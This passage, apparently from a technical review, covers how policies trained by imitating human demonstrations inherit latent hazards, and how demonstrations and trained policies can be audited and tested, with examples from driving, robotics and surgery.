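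Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when copying can succeed despite a hidden cause. Their main example is a policy trained on drone footage of a motorway, which shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the brake lights the drivers were watching. In a simplified version, every quantity has two possible values, and the light ahead is on half the time, whatever the footage shows. The driver uses the light to choose the right action every time and scores 1. A policy that perfectly reproduces the recorded frequencies picks between the two actions at random and scores 0.5 on average. More footage would not help, because no policy with these inputs can do better.

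The first result covers the easy case. If the policy sees everything the person acted on, and no other hidden factor affects both her action and the outcome, a policy that matches her recorded behaviour also matches her results. The second result covers policies that see less. Copying is guaranteed to work if and only if some set $Z$ of the policy's inputs satisfies

$$(Y \perp X \mid Z) \text{ in the diagram without the arrows out of } X$$

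where $X$ is the action and $Y$ the outcome. In words, once we know $Z$, whatever else influenced the person's action must tell us nothing more about the outcome, apart from the effect of the action itself. Suppose a driver goes slightly faster when a favourite song comes on, and the song affects safety in no other way. A policy that speeds up equally often at random times will have the same safety record. The brake light fails the test because it affects both what the driver does and whether doing it is safe. A later paper, *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), extends the criterion to tasks with several actions in a row.

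One remedy is to record the missing fact, for example by labeling each database in the log as live or test. But giving a policy more inputs can make it worse. Zhang and colleagues ran a synthetic test, based on drone recordings, in which the policy could also see whether the car on the left was braking. That car's driver reacted both to the brake light, which was hidden from the policy, and to the weather, which also affected the outcome. A policy that used only the speed of the car in front almost exactly matched the human drivers' distribution of outcomes, with a distance of 0.0018, where 0 is a perfect match. One that also used the left-hand car's braking had a distance of 0.2937. Braking on the left could mean either a lit brake light or bad weather, so using it mixes up the driver's reaction to the light with the effect of the weather.

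Developers can sometimes succeed even when the criterion fails, if they have a recorded quantity that carries the whole effect of the action on the outcome and can work out from the data how the policy would change it. They can then choose a policy that reproduces the quantity's recorded distribution. In a test with pictures of handwritten digits, this reduced the distance from 0.19 to 0.06. All of these methods start from a causal diagram that somebody has drawn, so they are of little use against a hidden cause that nobody has thought of.

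### The sealed bag

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) deliberately hid what made their demonstrations safe. They recorded 100 demonstrations in which a person used a remotely controlled robot arm to grip a bag of Skittles by its closed end and lift it. This would tip the sweets out of an open bag onto the table, but the researchers had sealed the opening from the inside, so nothing fell out in any demonstration.

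With an open bag, the trained policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, and in many of these it lost about 85% of the contents. A second policy of the same type learned from 100 demonstrations in which the person gripped the bag by the middle and lifted it without spilling. This policy spilled one Skittle across 15 runs.

An outcome filter would have kept all 200 demonstrations, because the seal kept the trigger probability at zero during recording. The dangerous grip also had a within-context share of 100% in the first set, so the policy had no safer example to follow. Removing the seal then made a spill likely. This failure doesn't contradict the causal results, which compare the policy with the person under the same conditions. On sealed bags, the first policy would presumably have spilled nothing, just like the person.

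The researchers also built a safety filter, a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out. It relies on a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after a given action. They trained this model on 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 the robot moved at random, in 150 a person picked up the bag without a spill, and in the other 150 the sweets spilled. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier to recognise spills.

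A spill becomes unavoidable before it becomes visible, for example once the robot has jerked up the closed end. The filter therefore estimates a value for each situation $z$:

$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\}$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the classifier's score, which is negative if the sweets have already spilled, and $z'$ is the situation the world model predicts after action $a$. A negative $V$ means the robot will spill the sweets whatever it does next. If the proposed action would bring $V$ down to 0.3 or less, the filter replaces it with the action predicted to be safest.

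With the filter on, the first policy spilled in four of 15 runs instead of 11, a reduction of 63.6%. Three of the four spills were a single Skittle, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. The filter didn't interfere with the careful policy, which again spilled one Skittle in 15 runs. It also worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. But when the researchers replayed a recorded unsafe lift with stiffer bags of M&Ms, the filter failed to prevent spills with two of the three varieties.

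The need for the 150 recordings of spills is the main obstacle to using such a filter against latent hazards. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the model needs some unsafe data. A developer with only the sealed-bag demonstrations would have no spills to train the model on, and might not think to collect any.

### Two experts with the same safety record

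In the bag experiment, the demonstrator's grip was dangerous on any open bag, but a policy can also become dangerous by copying a careful demonstrator. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) trained policies in the driving simulator CARLA on demonstrations from PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that has access to the exact position of every road user. By default, PDM-Lite slows down for a pedestrian who is about to step into the road, even if a parked vehicle still hides them from the car's camera.

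The researchers changed a few settings so that the program braked later and more sharply, stopping about four metres from a pedestrian who was by then in plain view. This change cut the trained policies' collisions with pedestrians to about a quarter of what they had been, without affecting the program's own collision rate.

The likely reason is that early braking gave the policies little to learn from. In the default demonstrations, the car often brakes when the camera shows only a parked van, but other times it drives past a similar van at full speed. The policy cannot tell these cases apart, so it learns an average of the two. In the demonstrations with later braking, a pedestrian is visible directly ahead at nearly every stop.

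A reviewer who watched the two versions drive would probably have preferred the default one, because braking early looks more careful, even though it produced worse training data. So neither a good safety record nor careful-looking driving is enough to certify a demonstrator's data.

Missing sensors can have the same effect. In one of the simulator's scenarios, an emergency vehicle approaches from behind and the car has to let it pass. The policy failed because it had no rear camera, and its laser scanner could not tell an ambulance from other vehicles. On a real road, a human driver would hear the siren, and a recording without sound would show her pulling over for no apparent reason.

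A follow-up study, *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), restricted the expert more thoroughly. The new expert ignores road users and traffic lights outside the policy's camera view. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and it treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across traffic. The last change was made because the old expert knew other vehicles' exact speeds and could therefore leave very small safety margins. Nguyen and colleagues call the old expert's demonstrations "successful but dangerous", because a policy that has to estimate those speeds from images will sometimes misjudge whether it has room to turn.

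The researchers trained the same model on equally large datasets from the old and new experts and tested it on two benchmarks. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations.

| | Longest6 v2 (2 km routes) | Bench2Drive (150 m routes) |
|---|---|---|
| Old expert's own score | 73 | 97.0 |
| New expert's own score | 73 | 96.8 |
| Policy trained on the old expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
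| Policy trained on the new expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |

On the longer routes, the policy's score rose by half, although its teacher's score did not change. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether human demonstrations would benefit from similar changes. The effect may well be smaller, because human drivers, like the policy, can't see through parked vans. But they can turn their heads, hear traffic and recognise that a pedestrian has noticed them, so some difference between teacher and policy remains.

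### Small errors and lost margins

Even a policy that sees everything the human saw will make errors, and a margin that is ample for the human may be too small for the policy. Suppose a driver passes parked cars with 30 cm to spare, and her position varies with a standard deviation of 5 cm. She would touch a car about once in a billion passes. A policy that copies her average path, but with a standard deviation of 20 cm, would touch one in about 7% of passes, even though its training data was accurate and no demonstration contained an unsafe act.

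One error can also lead to another. At night, Zimmerlin and colleagues' policy sometimes hit a pedestrian who became visible in the headlights only a few frames before the collision. The expert would already have been braking, so the demonstrations contained no examples of a car at full speed with a pedestrian just ahead. The researchers think the policy therefore never learned to brake in that situation.

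In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a limit on the damage that this kind of drift can do. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. Then

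$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The policy is in the same situations as the expert until its first error, so the chance that it makes an error at some point in the run is at most $T\epsilon$. After an error, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at each of the at most $T$ remaining steps. Multiplying these two bounds gives $T^2\epsilon$.

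If a policy makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions, its extra cost over ten seconds is at most 1 out of a possible 100. Over 100 seconds it is at most 100 out of a possible 1,000, so a task ten times as long has a limit a hundred times as high. For some tasks the extra cost does grow this fast. The limit is much lower if mistakes are easy to repair. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$ if the expert could take over after any single error and finish with at most $u$ in added cost. This result requires $\epsilon$ to be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into.

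The quadratic bound compares the policy only with its demonstrator. A policy that copies every rolling stop exactly has an $\epsilon$ of zero, so the bound guarantees that it will do no worse than the human drivers on the same roads. The policy may still be unsafe if those drivers were lucky or if it will run on busier roads.

Later theory has revised the picture in both directions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses policies trained with the log-likelihood loss, the usual one for language models, on an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. With $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

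$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side measures how much whole runs of the trained policy differ from the expert's. The length of a run does not appear on the right, so longer tasks don't necessarily need more demonstrations unless they also need a larger set of candidates. This is encouraging for coding agents, which choose from a fixed list of tokens, although human programmers don't always act the same way in the same situation.

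The theory is more pessimistic for cars and robots, which choose continuous quantities such as a steering angle or a force. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that is stable by itself. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes from that proof that a better learning procedure cannot remove the problem, and studies changes to how developers collect the data.

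### Steering demonstrations towards danger

In DAgger, the remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues, developers run the partly trained policy, ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, add the answers to the dataset and retrain. This supplies examples of recovery, but it requires letting an unreliable policy act, which is hard to justify with a patient or on a public road.

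*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the expert in control and disturbs them instead. While the expert steers, a program adds a push $d^*$ to each command, so the robot carries out

$$\pi^G(x) = \pi^*(x) + d^*(x)$$

where $x$ is the robot's current state. The push is in whichever direction brings the robot closest to a failure such as a collision, and the program varies its maximum strength at random. The dataset stores only the expert's own command, so the policy learns the correction and not the push. SRT-H's developers did something similar by hand when they put their surgical robot in bad positions and then recorded the recovery.

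In one test, a person flew a small quadrotor between obstacles with a game controller. The researchers then flew each trained policy five times through each of four obstacle courses, two of which were new to it. The policy trained by ordinary behaviour cloning crashed in 11 of its 20 flights, while the SAFE-GIL policy never crashed. Twenty flights without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

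Stronger pushes made the policies safer but somewhat less efficient. A simulated wheeled robot collided in 19% of runs when the pushes could reach 20% of its maximum turning rate, and in 7% when they could reach 60%. Its safe runs became about 6% worse on average, on a measure that combines distance from the goal and energy use. Random pushes did not make the robot safer, so the direction of the push matters.

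SAFE-GIL needs equations for how the robot moves, and its calculations become impractical for complicated robots. MPC-SafeGIL, introduced in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025), instead tries hundreds of possible command sequences in a simulator to find the most dangerous push. A quadrotor trained with it flew safely in 73% of simulated runs, compared with 41% for ordinary cloning. In real flights with the same arrangement of obstacles, it avoided collisions in nine of 12 runs, compared with three of 12 for ordinary cloning.

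In the real flights, the cloned policy correctly backed away from an obstacle but kept flying backwards even after a clear path had opened. Its expert had rarely needed to fly backwards, so the ordinary demonstrations contained few examples of what to do next. The MPC-SafeGIL policy backed away, turned and flew through the gap.

Qiu and colleagues got mixed results from simpler methods. Random pushes helped a simulated racing car, though less than targeted pushes did, and didn't help a simulated four-legged robot. The racing car performed worse with DAgger than with ordinary cloning, because the scripted expert chose poor actions from positions it would never have reached by itself. Pushes that are too strong are also counterproductive, since they put the robot in situations from which even the expert can't recover.

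Both methods require developers to define failure in advance and assume that the expert's corrections are worth copying. They therefore suit a known danger, such as an obstacle, better than a latent hazard that nobody has identified. For example, pushing the robot arm around during the sealed-bag demonstrations would not have spilled any sweets, so the person steering it would have had no correction to demonstrate.

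## How can demonstrations be audited before training?

Auditors can review a random sample of demonstrations, or use a program to pick out suspicious ones for people to check. Random review can find common practices but takes too long to find rare ones. A program can search every recording but may raise thousands of false alarms. Each method also misses certain kinds of hazard.

### How many recordings to review

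If a practice occurs in a fraction $p$ of demonstrations, a random sample of $n$ contains no case with probability $(1-p)^n$. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one case needs this probability to be 0.05 or less, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. If one demonstration in 10,000 contains the practice, the auditor needs to review about 30,000. At two minutes each, the review takes 1,000 hours.

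Solving the formula for the frequency gives the rule of three. An auditor who finds no case in $n$ random recordings can conclude with 95% confidence that the practice occurs in less than $3/n$ of all recordings. After 3,000 recordings without a case, the limit is 0.1%, which allows for up to about 1,000 cases in a million demonstrations. Both calculations assume that the auditor recognises every case. An auditor who notices only half of them needs twice as many recordings.

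Sampling within a context takes much less work. Suppose a million driving demonstrations contain 100 unsafe passes, all of them among 2,000 recordings of narrow streets with parked vans. The within-context share is 5%, so an auditor who reviews 59 of those recordings at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe pass. The auditor must first suspect narrow streets, but this method most easily finds practices with a high within-context share, which are also the ones a policy is most likely to repeat.

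### False alarms

Suppose a program detects 90% of unsafe demonstrations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of safe ones (its specificity). If 100 of a million demonstrations are unsafe, it flags 90 of those and about 10,000 safe ones, so about one flag in 112 is correct. The program is still useful, because a reviewer who checked demonstrations at random would find an unsafe one about once in 10,000.

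Checking the flagged recordings again removes most of the false alarms, if the new check's mistakes are independent of the earlier ones. The table uses the same assumed accuracy for every check.

| | Unsafe demonstrations remaining | Safe demonstrations remaining | Share that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After one check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After two checks | 81 | 100 | 45% |
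| After three checks | 73 | 1 | 99% |

Each check misses a tenth of the unsafe demonstrations that reach it. An auditor who wants to miss fewer of them can run two checks on every demonstration and review whatever either one flags. This catches 99 of the 100 unsafe demonstrations but raises about 19,900 false alarms.

A second check is much more useful if its errors are independent of the first's. If half of the false alarms come from traffic lights that the dataset wrongly records as red, a second program that reads the same labels will repeat them. About 5,050 safe demonstrations then remain flagged after two checks, instead of 100. A person who looks at the lights in the video would not make the same mistake.

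### Written rules

An auditor can write down what a safe demonstrator should do and have a program test every recording against it, as Esterle and colleagues did with German traffic rules. Many latent hazards are omissions, in which a person does something risky without taking a precaution first. In temporal logic, the rule against such an omission is

$$\Box(\text{risky act} \Rightarrow O\,\text{precaution})$$

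where the box means "at every moment" and $O$ means "at some earlier point". The risky act could be crossing a stop line, cutting the cystic duct or deleting a folder, and the matching precautions are standing still, confirming the anatomy and making a backup. A variant called metric temporal logic adds time limits, so the rule can require the car to have stood still within the last few seconds.

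Some versions also measure how far a person was from breaking the rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) recommends such scores for vague requirements like keeping a sufficient distance. In an example from *FixDrive* (2025) with a speed limit of 60 km/h, the score is the lowest value of 60 minus the speed, so a drive that peaks at 90 km/h scores −30. An auditor can therefore rank recordings by score and start with the worst. The program can also find when the score first drops below a chosen warning level, which in the example happens five time steps before the car breaks the limit.

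Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, applied Chinese traffic law to recordings of a motorway and a junction. Their program flagged a vehicle travelling at 70 km/h only 8.12 metres behind the vehicle ahead, a gap of about 0.4 seconds. It also flagged a car for driving at 58 km/h in a lane with a 110 km/h minimum, though driving that slowly may be safer in heavy traffic. At the junction, it required turning cars to follow an exact circular arc, so it recorded many violations that were probably harmless.

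The law doesn't define every limit, so Yu and colleagues took some from the drivers' own behaviour. For example, they allowed a car to straddle a lane line for up to six seconds because 99.92% of lane changes took less time. Limits chosen this way can reveal an unusual driver, but not an unsafe practice that most drivers share, because that practice sets the limit.

An auditor also has to choose which rules to encode. Manas and colleagues note that encoding a whole traffic code takes a lot of work, so researchers often start with part of it, such as the rules for motorways. They also describe "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance. With a rulebook, a program could avoid flagging a driver who crossed a line to prevent a collision.

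Rule programs can be accurate when their inputs are good. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested one on 20 automated vehicles driving on real roads among simulated traffic, and experts confirmed all of its results. But the researchers designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations. Even a program with a fairly high false-alarm rate can look accurate when violations are common, so the test is weak evidence of how this one would perform on a million ordinary drives.

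Static analysers check code against rules without running it. Some, such as Semgrep, search for unsafe patterns, and others follow a user's text from where it enters the program to where it reaches a database query. They can check every line of finished code, but not the commands the programmer ran while writing it. A rule applied to the full trace, which includes those commands, can find a deletion with no earlier backup, but it can't determine whether the files were worth keeping.

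In surgery, the rule is easy to write but hard to apply, because a program has to decide from video whether the surgeon achieved the critical view of safety, and surgeons themselves disagree about that. In the Sichuan study, experts had to correct the software's results.

### Anomalies and quality scores

Anomaly detection looks for unusual recordings without needing a written rule. A common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the recordings at random values of measurements such as average speed. Unusual recordings tend to end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones.

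Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested this on simulated demonstrations of a robot arm carrying an object to a goal, 40% of which were defective. Bedi measured performance as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defect-free demonstration scores better than a randomly chosen defective one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The isolation forest scored 0.97 when the defects were shaky or interrupted movements, but only 0.54 when the arm moved normally and dropped the object by opening its gripper too early.

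The forest used only summaries of the arm's actions, and opening the gripper is a normal action that was wrong only because of where it happened. A method that also compared the arm's positions with those in similar demonstrations scored 0.86. Bedi chose the defects partly to produce this contrast, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. An outcome filter would also have caught these defects, since the object never reached the goal. A rolling stop at an empty junction would be harder to detect, because the car's speed and position match those of other drivers.

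A program can also appear to detect a defect when it is measuring something else. In a second experiment, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) found that five measures separated sound and defective demonstrations perfectly. But the defective ones had run until the 500-step time limit, while the sound ones had ended after about 325 steps. Once all the recordings had the same length, the five measures scored between 0.44 and 0.76.

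Bedi also reports that the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.80, produced a policy that succeeded 13% of the time, while one with an AUROC of 0.64 produced a policy that succeeded 90% of the time. This comparison is hard to interpret because only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were sound and each detector kept 60, so every training set contained at least 44 defective ones. Removing defects can explain only part of the difference between the policies.

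Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, found the same dependence on length in a published quality score that adds up the frequencies in a robot's movement. For a demonstration with $T$ recorded positions $x_t$, they proved that the score equals

$$W = T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t\rVert^2$$

This sum doesn't depend on the order of the positions, so the score can't distinguish smooth movement from jerky movement. On a task where a robot fits a square nut onto a peg, the score ranked demonstrations almost exactly by length, with a correlation of 0.999.

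A robot policy trained on the shortest half of the nut demonstrations succeeded in 76.5% of runs, compared with 70.7% for one trained on a random half. But preferring short demonstrations could be harmful when hazards are latent, because skipping a precaution saves time. Suppose half of the demonstrations omit a five-second check and all are otherwise equally long. A developer who keeps the shortest half would remove every example of the check.

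### Disagreement with a cloned policy

Instead of choosing measurements in advance, an auditor can train a policy and look for demonstrations it has trouble predicting. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, call their version BED. It gives each demonstration $D_i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights and the policy together to minimise

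$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\left(\pi_\theta(s)-a\right)^2$$

where $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the policy's action in situation $s$ and $a$ is the person's. The weights have to add up to the number of demonstrations the developer believes to be sound. The sum is smallest when the demonstrations with the largest errors have a weight of zero, and the developer discards these. The version tested on robots also compares each demonstration's path with the average path.

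The method assumes that sound demonstrations outnumber faulty ones and resemble one another more closely. To test it, Sojib and Begum collected the Layman dataset, which contains 1,200 demonstrations, including errors, by 15 people with no experience of robotics. They mixed faulty demonstrations with expert ones in sets of 70 to 150, with faulty ones making up 20% of each set. The table combines five tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a spoon in a cup.

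| Faulty demonstrations | Missed by BED |
|---|---|
| Clumsy, but the person completed the task | 8 of 104 |
| Clumsy, and the person failed | 15 of 104 |
| Deliberately wrong, such as throwing the spoon on the table | 27 of 104 |

Removing the flagged demonstrations often helped a lot. When the data contained clumsy failures, removal raised the robot's success at putting the spoon in the cup from 20% of runs to all of them. BED missed the most bad demonstrations in the deliberately wrong group, which the researchers attribute to the experts' skilled movements. A latent hazard in a competent person's demonstration would probably be at least as hard to detect.

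BED could also raise too many false alarms when faults are rare. In one test, the researchers ran it on 150 demonstrations without specifying how many were faulty. When 15 were faulty, it missed five of them and rejected two of the 135 sound ones. At that rate, it would reject about 15,000 of every million sound demonstrations. The researchers didn't test BED on datasets with less than 10% faulty demonstrations.

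Tesla's figure implies that almost everyone rolls through stop signs, so BED's first assumption is false there, and BED would tend to reject the full stops. An auditor who reviewed the rejected demonstrations instead of deleting them could still notice that a few drivers stopped where the others rolled, and ask which group was right. If every driver had rolled through, the auditor would not find this disagreement in the data.

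### Language and vision models as reviewers

An auditor can also describe an unsafe practice in ordinary words and ask a language or vision model to mark where it occurs. The model can consider context that is hard to express as a formal rule. For example, it can read a user's request and judge whether a coding agent had permission to change a failing test.

Manas and colleagues describe a similar system for planning a car's actions. It looks up the traffic laws that apply to the scene, such as the duty to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, and a language model then works out what the car should do. An auditor could apply the same two steps to recordings, although the system is still experimental.

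In the coding study by Tang and colleagues, a second pass rejected almost half of the episodes that a language model had proposed, which gives some idea of the error rate. The model was searching for users' complaints, so accuracy could be higher or lower in a search for a specific unsafe practice.

An auditor can measure how accurately a model flags hazards by adding recordings already known to be safe or unsafe. If the model flags 45 of 50 unsafe recordings, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but with so few examples the true figure could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The auditor needs many more safe recordings to measure the false-alarm rate, because even a 1% rate produces thousands of false flags in a large dataset.

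Such a test covers only the practices the auditor thought to include. A model asked to report "anything unsafe" could find others, but it may miss unsafe practices that were common in its training data. For instance, a model trained on popular setup guides that put access keys in configuration files might not report that practice.

### Tracing bad behaviour to demonstrations

Data attribution starts from a policy's behaviour and estimates which demonstrations caused it. It requires a trial policy, so developers can use it only between a first round of training and the final one. The standard tool is the influence function, which estimates how a behaviour would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training:

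$$\Psi(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the policy's loss on demonstration $z$, and $f$ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of a particular action. The term $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$ is the change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ when $z$ gets more weight. The matrix $H$ describes how steeply the overall training loss rises around the current parameters, so the change is small in directions that the rest of the data tightly constrains. Multiplying by $\nabla_\theta f$ gives the resulting change in $f$. Developers can therefore score every demonstration without retraining the policy each time.

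In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) apply this to a robot's success rate. They run the policy, score each rollout 1 for success or −1 for failure, and compute how much each demonstration influenced the actions in that rollout. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely.

One CUPID experiment involved something close to a latent hazard. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, and two-thirds of the demonstrators slid the bin into place while the rest picked it up and moved it. Sliding worked in every demonstration. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The policy slid the bin in every run and failed each time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

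In another experiment, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf without toppling a second book that sometimes lay on top. In the demonstrations, people had more often pulled horizontally when the background was white, so the policy pulled horizontally against a white background even when this made the upper book fall. After CUPID removed half of the demonstrations, the success rate rose from 44% to 84%.

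For CUPID to work, the researchers had to produce the failures. With an ordinary bin, every slide would have counted as a success and raised the sliding demonstrations' scores. The researchers used 25 rollouts for each real task, and a trigger that appears once in 10,000 runs has only about a 0.25% chance of appearing in any of them. An auditor concerned about rolling stops could use a written rule to detect them and score those rollouts as failures, even when the junction is empty. The mathematics allows this, but Agia and colleagues tested only task success.

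Later work casts some doubt on how stable the scores are. Xu and colleagues repeated the method on the nut task, starting with 300 successful demonstrations by people of varying skill.

| Demonstrations kept | Selected by CUPID | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| 150 | 77.2% | 70.7% |
| 225 | 82.0% | 76.3% |

A policy trained on all 300 demonstrations succeeded in 79.7% of runs. None of CUPID's gains over random selection or the full dataset was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also ran the scoring three times, each with a new policy and new rollouts, and the rankings agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.31.

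This was a difficult test for CUPID, since Agia and colleagues had already found that removing almost any demonstration from this task made the policy worse. But *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also reports that scores are unstable when a method adds up influence over a whole set of successful runs, as CUPID does. An auditor would do better to use the scores to choose which recordings to review than to decide which to delete.

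A newer method, *RoboDrop* (2026), saves memory by using only part of the policy and compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. Its tests use the operator's skill as a proxy for demonstration quality. This is reasonable for detecting clumsiness, but a skilled operator's unsafe habit would count as good data.

### Estimating what the audits missed

Two audits of the same data can give an estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals they can't all catch. Suppose audit A finds 60 unsafe demonstrations, audit B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. B found half of A's cases. If B finds half of all cases, its 50 imply a total of 100:

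$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\,n_B}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of cases each audit found, and $m$ is the number found by both. Together the audits found 80 different cases, so about 20 remain unseen. Chance alone gives the total a 95% interval of about 84 to 115. People also have to confirm the cases before they are counted, because a false alarm in only one audit raises the estimate.

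The estimate is too low if some cases are hard for both audits. Suppose there are 200 unsafe demonstrations, 100 obvious and 100 subtle. Each audit independently finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so each finds 100. Both audits find 81 of the same obvious cases and one of the same subtle ones, which gives an estimate of $100 \times 100 / 82$, or about 122. Together they have found 118 different cases, so the auditor expects about four more, but 82 remain.

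The estimate leaves out cases that neither audit can detect. If both audits search for speeding and red lights, their lists may overlap almost completely while every rolling stop goes unnoticed. Audits that use different evidence, such as a rule applied to speed data and a person watching video, are less likely to miss the same cases. The estimate can also be too high if the lists overlap less than they would by chance, for example because one audit works better on daytime recordings and the other on night-time ones.

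Auditors can check the estimate by reviewing a random sample of recordings that nothing flagged. This can catch hazards that both programs miss, if the reviewer recognises them, but it takes a lot of work. By the rule of three, an auditor would need to review 150,000 unflagged recordings and find no hazards before concluding that a million such recordings contain fewer than 20.

### What standards and law require

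ISO/PAS 8800 is a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024. It calls for developers to set safety requirements for their datasets, check the data against those requirements, and analyse how shortcomings in the data could cause unsafe behaviour.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act binds only providers of systems the law classes as high-risk. They must document where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, and must look for gaps and for biases that could affect people's health and safety. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. An accurate recording of a rolling stop contains no error in the ordinary sense, so the duty to look for biases that affect safety seems more likely to cover it.

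The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates for these rules, which lawmakers postponed. They apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain recruitment systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk product component. Article 10 doesn't apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle legislation, and a coding agent is not high-risk merely because it writes software.

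The technical standards that are meant to explain how to comply are late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

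## How can a trained policy be tested for behaviour too rare to turn up in ordinary trials?

Testers can count how often the policy follows an unsafe practice instead of how often harm results, or deliberately include the trigger in the test. If the practice is rare, they can make dangerous situations more common in simulation, then correct the result for the added frequency. For language and coding models, they can also compare the policy with a related one that misbehaves more often. Most of these methods save much testing when testers guess roughly where the danger lies, but a wrong guess can make the results badly wrong.

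### Count the practice or supply the trigger

Suppose a car's policy rolls through 90% of empty stop-sign junctions, and one roll in 10,000 leads to a collision. If engineers send the car through 1,000 such junctions and count collisions, they have a 91% chance of seeing none, because the trial will probably have no cyclist coming out from behind a van, just as the training data had none. If they instead count the times the car crossed the line without stopping, they will find about 900.

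Near-miss measures, such as the time to collision that *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses, don't solve this problem, because they need a second road user.

Engineers can also supply the trigger, for example by moving a dummy cyclist out from behind a parked van in every run. Fifty runs would show roughly how often the car hits it. For a coding agent, they could add a colleague's work to a shared branch just before the agent pushes its own, and see whether the agent overwrites it. Testers can only count practices or supply triggers that they have thought of. They should still do both, since a tester who never thought of rolling stops might think of cyclists.

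Ordinary trials are not enough when the policy follows a hazardous practice only occasionally. By the rule of three, testers need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000 runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot failed in about 0.036% of simulated runs. At that rate, it takes around 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. If the real robot failed at the same rate, 50 runs would have a 98% chance of showing no failures.

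### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting for it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a situation $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. Testers draw $n$ situations from $q$ and estimate the ordinary crash rate as

$$\hat P(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{crash in } x_i]$$

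The last term is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The ratio in front of it is a weight, so if the test makes a situation 5,000 times as common as it is on the road, each crash in that situation counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

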